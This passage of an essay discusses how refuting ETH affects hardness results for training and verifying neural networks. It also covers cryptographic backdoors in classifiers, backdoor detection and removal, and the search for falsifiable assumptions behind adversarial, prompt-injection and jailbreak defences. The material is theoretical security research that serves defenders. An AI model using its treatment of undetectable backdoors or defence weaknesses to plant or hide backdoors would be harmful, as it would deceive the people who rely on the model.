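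The training paper proves that fitting even a single ReLU to data as well as possible is NP-hard, and this result still holds. The paper's time bounds rely on two separate hypotheses. Gap-ETH is the hypothesis that even telling satisfiable formulas from formulas that are far from satisfiable takes exponential time. Any algorithm that decides satisfiability can do this, so the refutation of ETH also refuted Gap-ETH. Brunner and colleagues prove a close substitute from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, and this substitute should preserve many of the bounds with slightly smaller exponents. The other hypothesis concerns finding unusually dense parts of a graph. The new algorithms refute it only if the graphs are sparse enough to describe with a 3-SAT formula of proportional size.

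A bound may still be true after the assumption supporting it has been weakened. ETH had ruled out a fast algorithm for cluster editing, the problem of changing at most k edges so that a graph splits into groups whose members are all joined. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now gives one, but this required a new proof because the existing reductions didn't transfer the faster algorithm to cluster editing. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports no known improvement of this kind for a number of problems whose solution has to be connected. The bounds on neural networks could turn out to be true or false.

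### Why verification takes as long as before

Removing a lower bound doesn't provide a faster program. The new 3-SAT algorithms are the obvious candidates for one, but Szeider calculated a threshold of 2^131071 variables for OpenAI's algorithm. A trillion-parameter model written as a formula, with 10,000 variables for each parameter, would have only about 2^53.

ETH also never limited verification programs in practice. They rule out large groups of inputs at once and split the remaining cases, so their running time depends on how well this works on a particular network. When one runs out of time on an image classifier, the cause might be loose estimates or too many cases, and neither changed in October.

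### Who benefits when an assumption fails?

If someone found a fast way to invert every one-way function, attackers could forge the signatures that Garg and colleagues' classifier relies on, but inspectors could use the same method to find signature-based backdoors. Weaker cryptography would hurt defenders who rely on hardness and help those who search for something hidden, so it is neither good nor bad for machine-learning security in general.

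A bank that suspects its loan classifier has a backdoor can keep a copy of the weights and examine it again when better methods exist, just as an attacker can store encrypted messages to read later. The bank may not find the backdoor for years, after many bad loans, but the dishonest trainer can't alter the copy to hide it again.

A practical proof that P = NP would help attackers and defenders much more. It would help attackers find errors and let defenders certify networks exactly. Defenders could also search efficiently for robust networks, because the higher complexity class of robust training would collapse into P as well. Building a robust image classifier would then depend on whether one exists and whether there are enough examples to identify it.

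### Defences without a named assumption

Most defences in use don't appear in the table because they aren't based on a stated hard problem, so there are no reductions to show which of them a new attack affects. Athalye and colleagues had to examine image defences one at a time to learn how many hid their gradients. Designers could then check new defences for this flaw, but a defence without it could still be weak.

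To name an assumption, designers of a defence would have to specify how to draw inputs at random, what the attacker may change, how a program can recognise success, and how much computation they believe is too little to succeed. They would then have to prove that any attack on the defence that uses less computation than that would solve the stated problem. Garg and colleagues point out that their game is falsifiable if training and drawing inputs both take polynomial time.

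Such a test could work for photographs. A referee could draw from a pool of unpublished pictures and count an answer as wrong if it differs from the original label. It would also suit prompt injection, but jailbreaks have no agreed definition of success, so an attacker who succeeded might be unable to prove it.

An assumption can be testable without being useful. Someone could assume that no attack using fewer than 2^60 operations per picture raises the error rate of RobustBench's top model above 30% at the usual perturbation budget. This is at least plausible, since AutoAttack reaches 26.29%, and anyone could try to refute it. But it covers only one model, and we would learn as little about other models from refuting it as we learn about other ciphers from breaking one new cipher. A better assumption would cover every network that a given training method produces from given data.

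The closest attempts make assumptions about the attacker or the data, not about which problems are hard to compute. Shi and colleagues' proof for a classifier with hidden random bits assumes limits on what the attacker knows and when they may send queries. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' method for removing backdoors assumes that the true labels are close to a simple function. Someone could check these assumptions, but without a named hard problem, a company that learns of a successful attack on a rival's filter still has to try the attack on its own filter.
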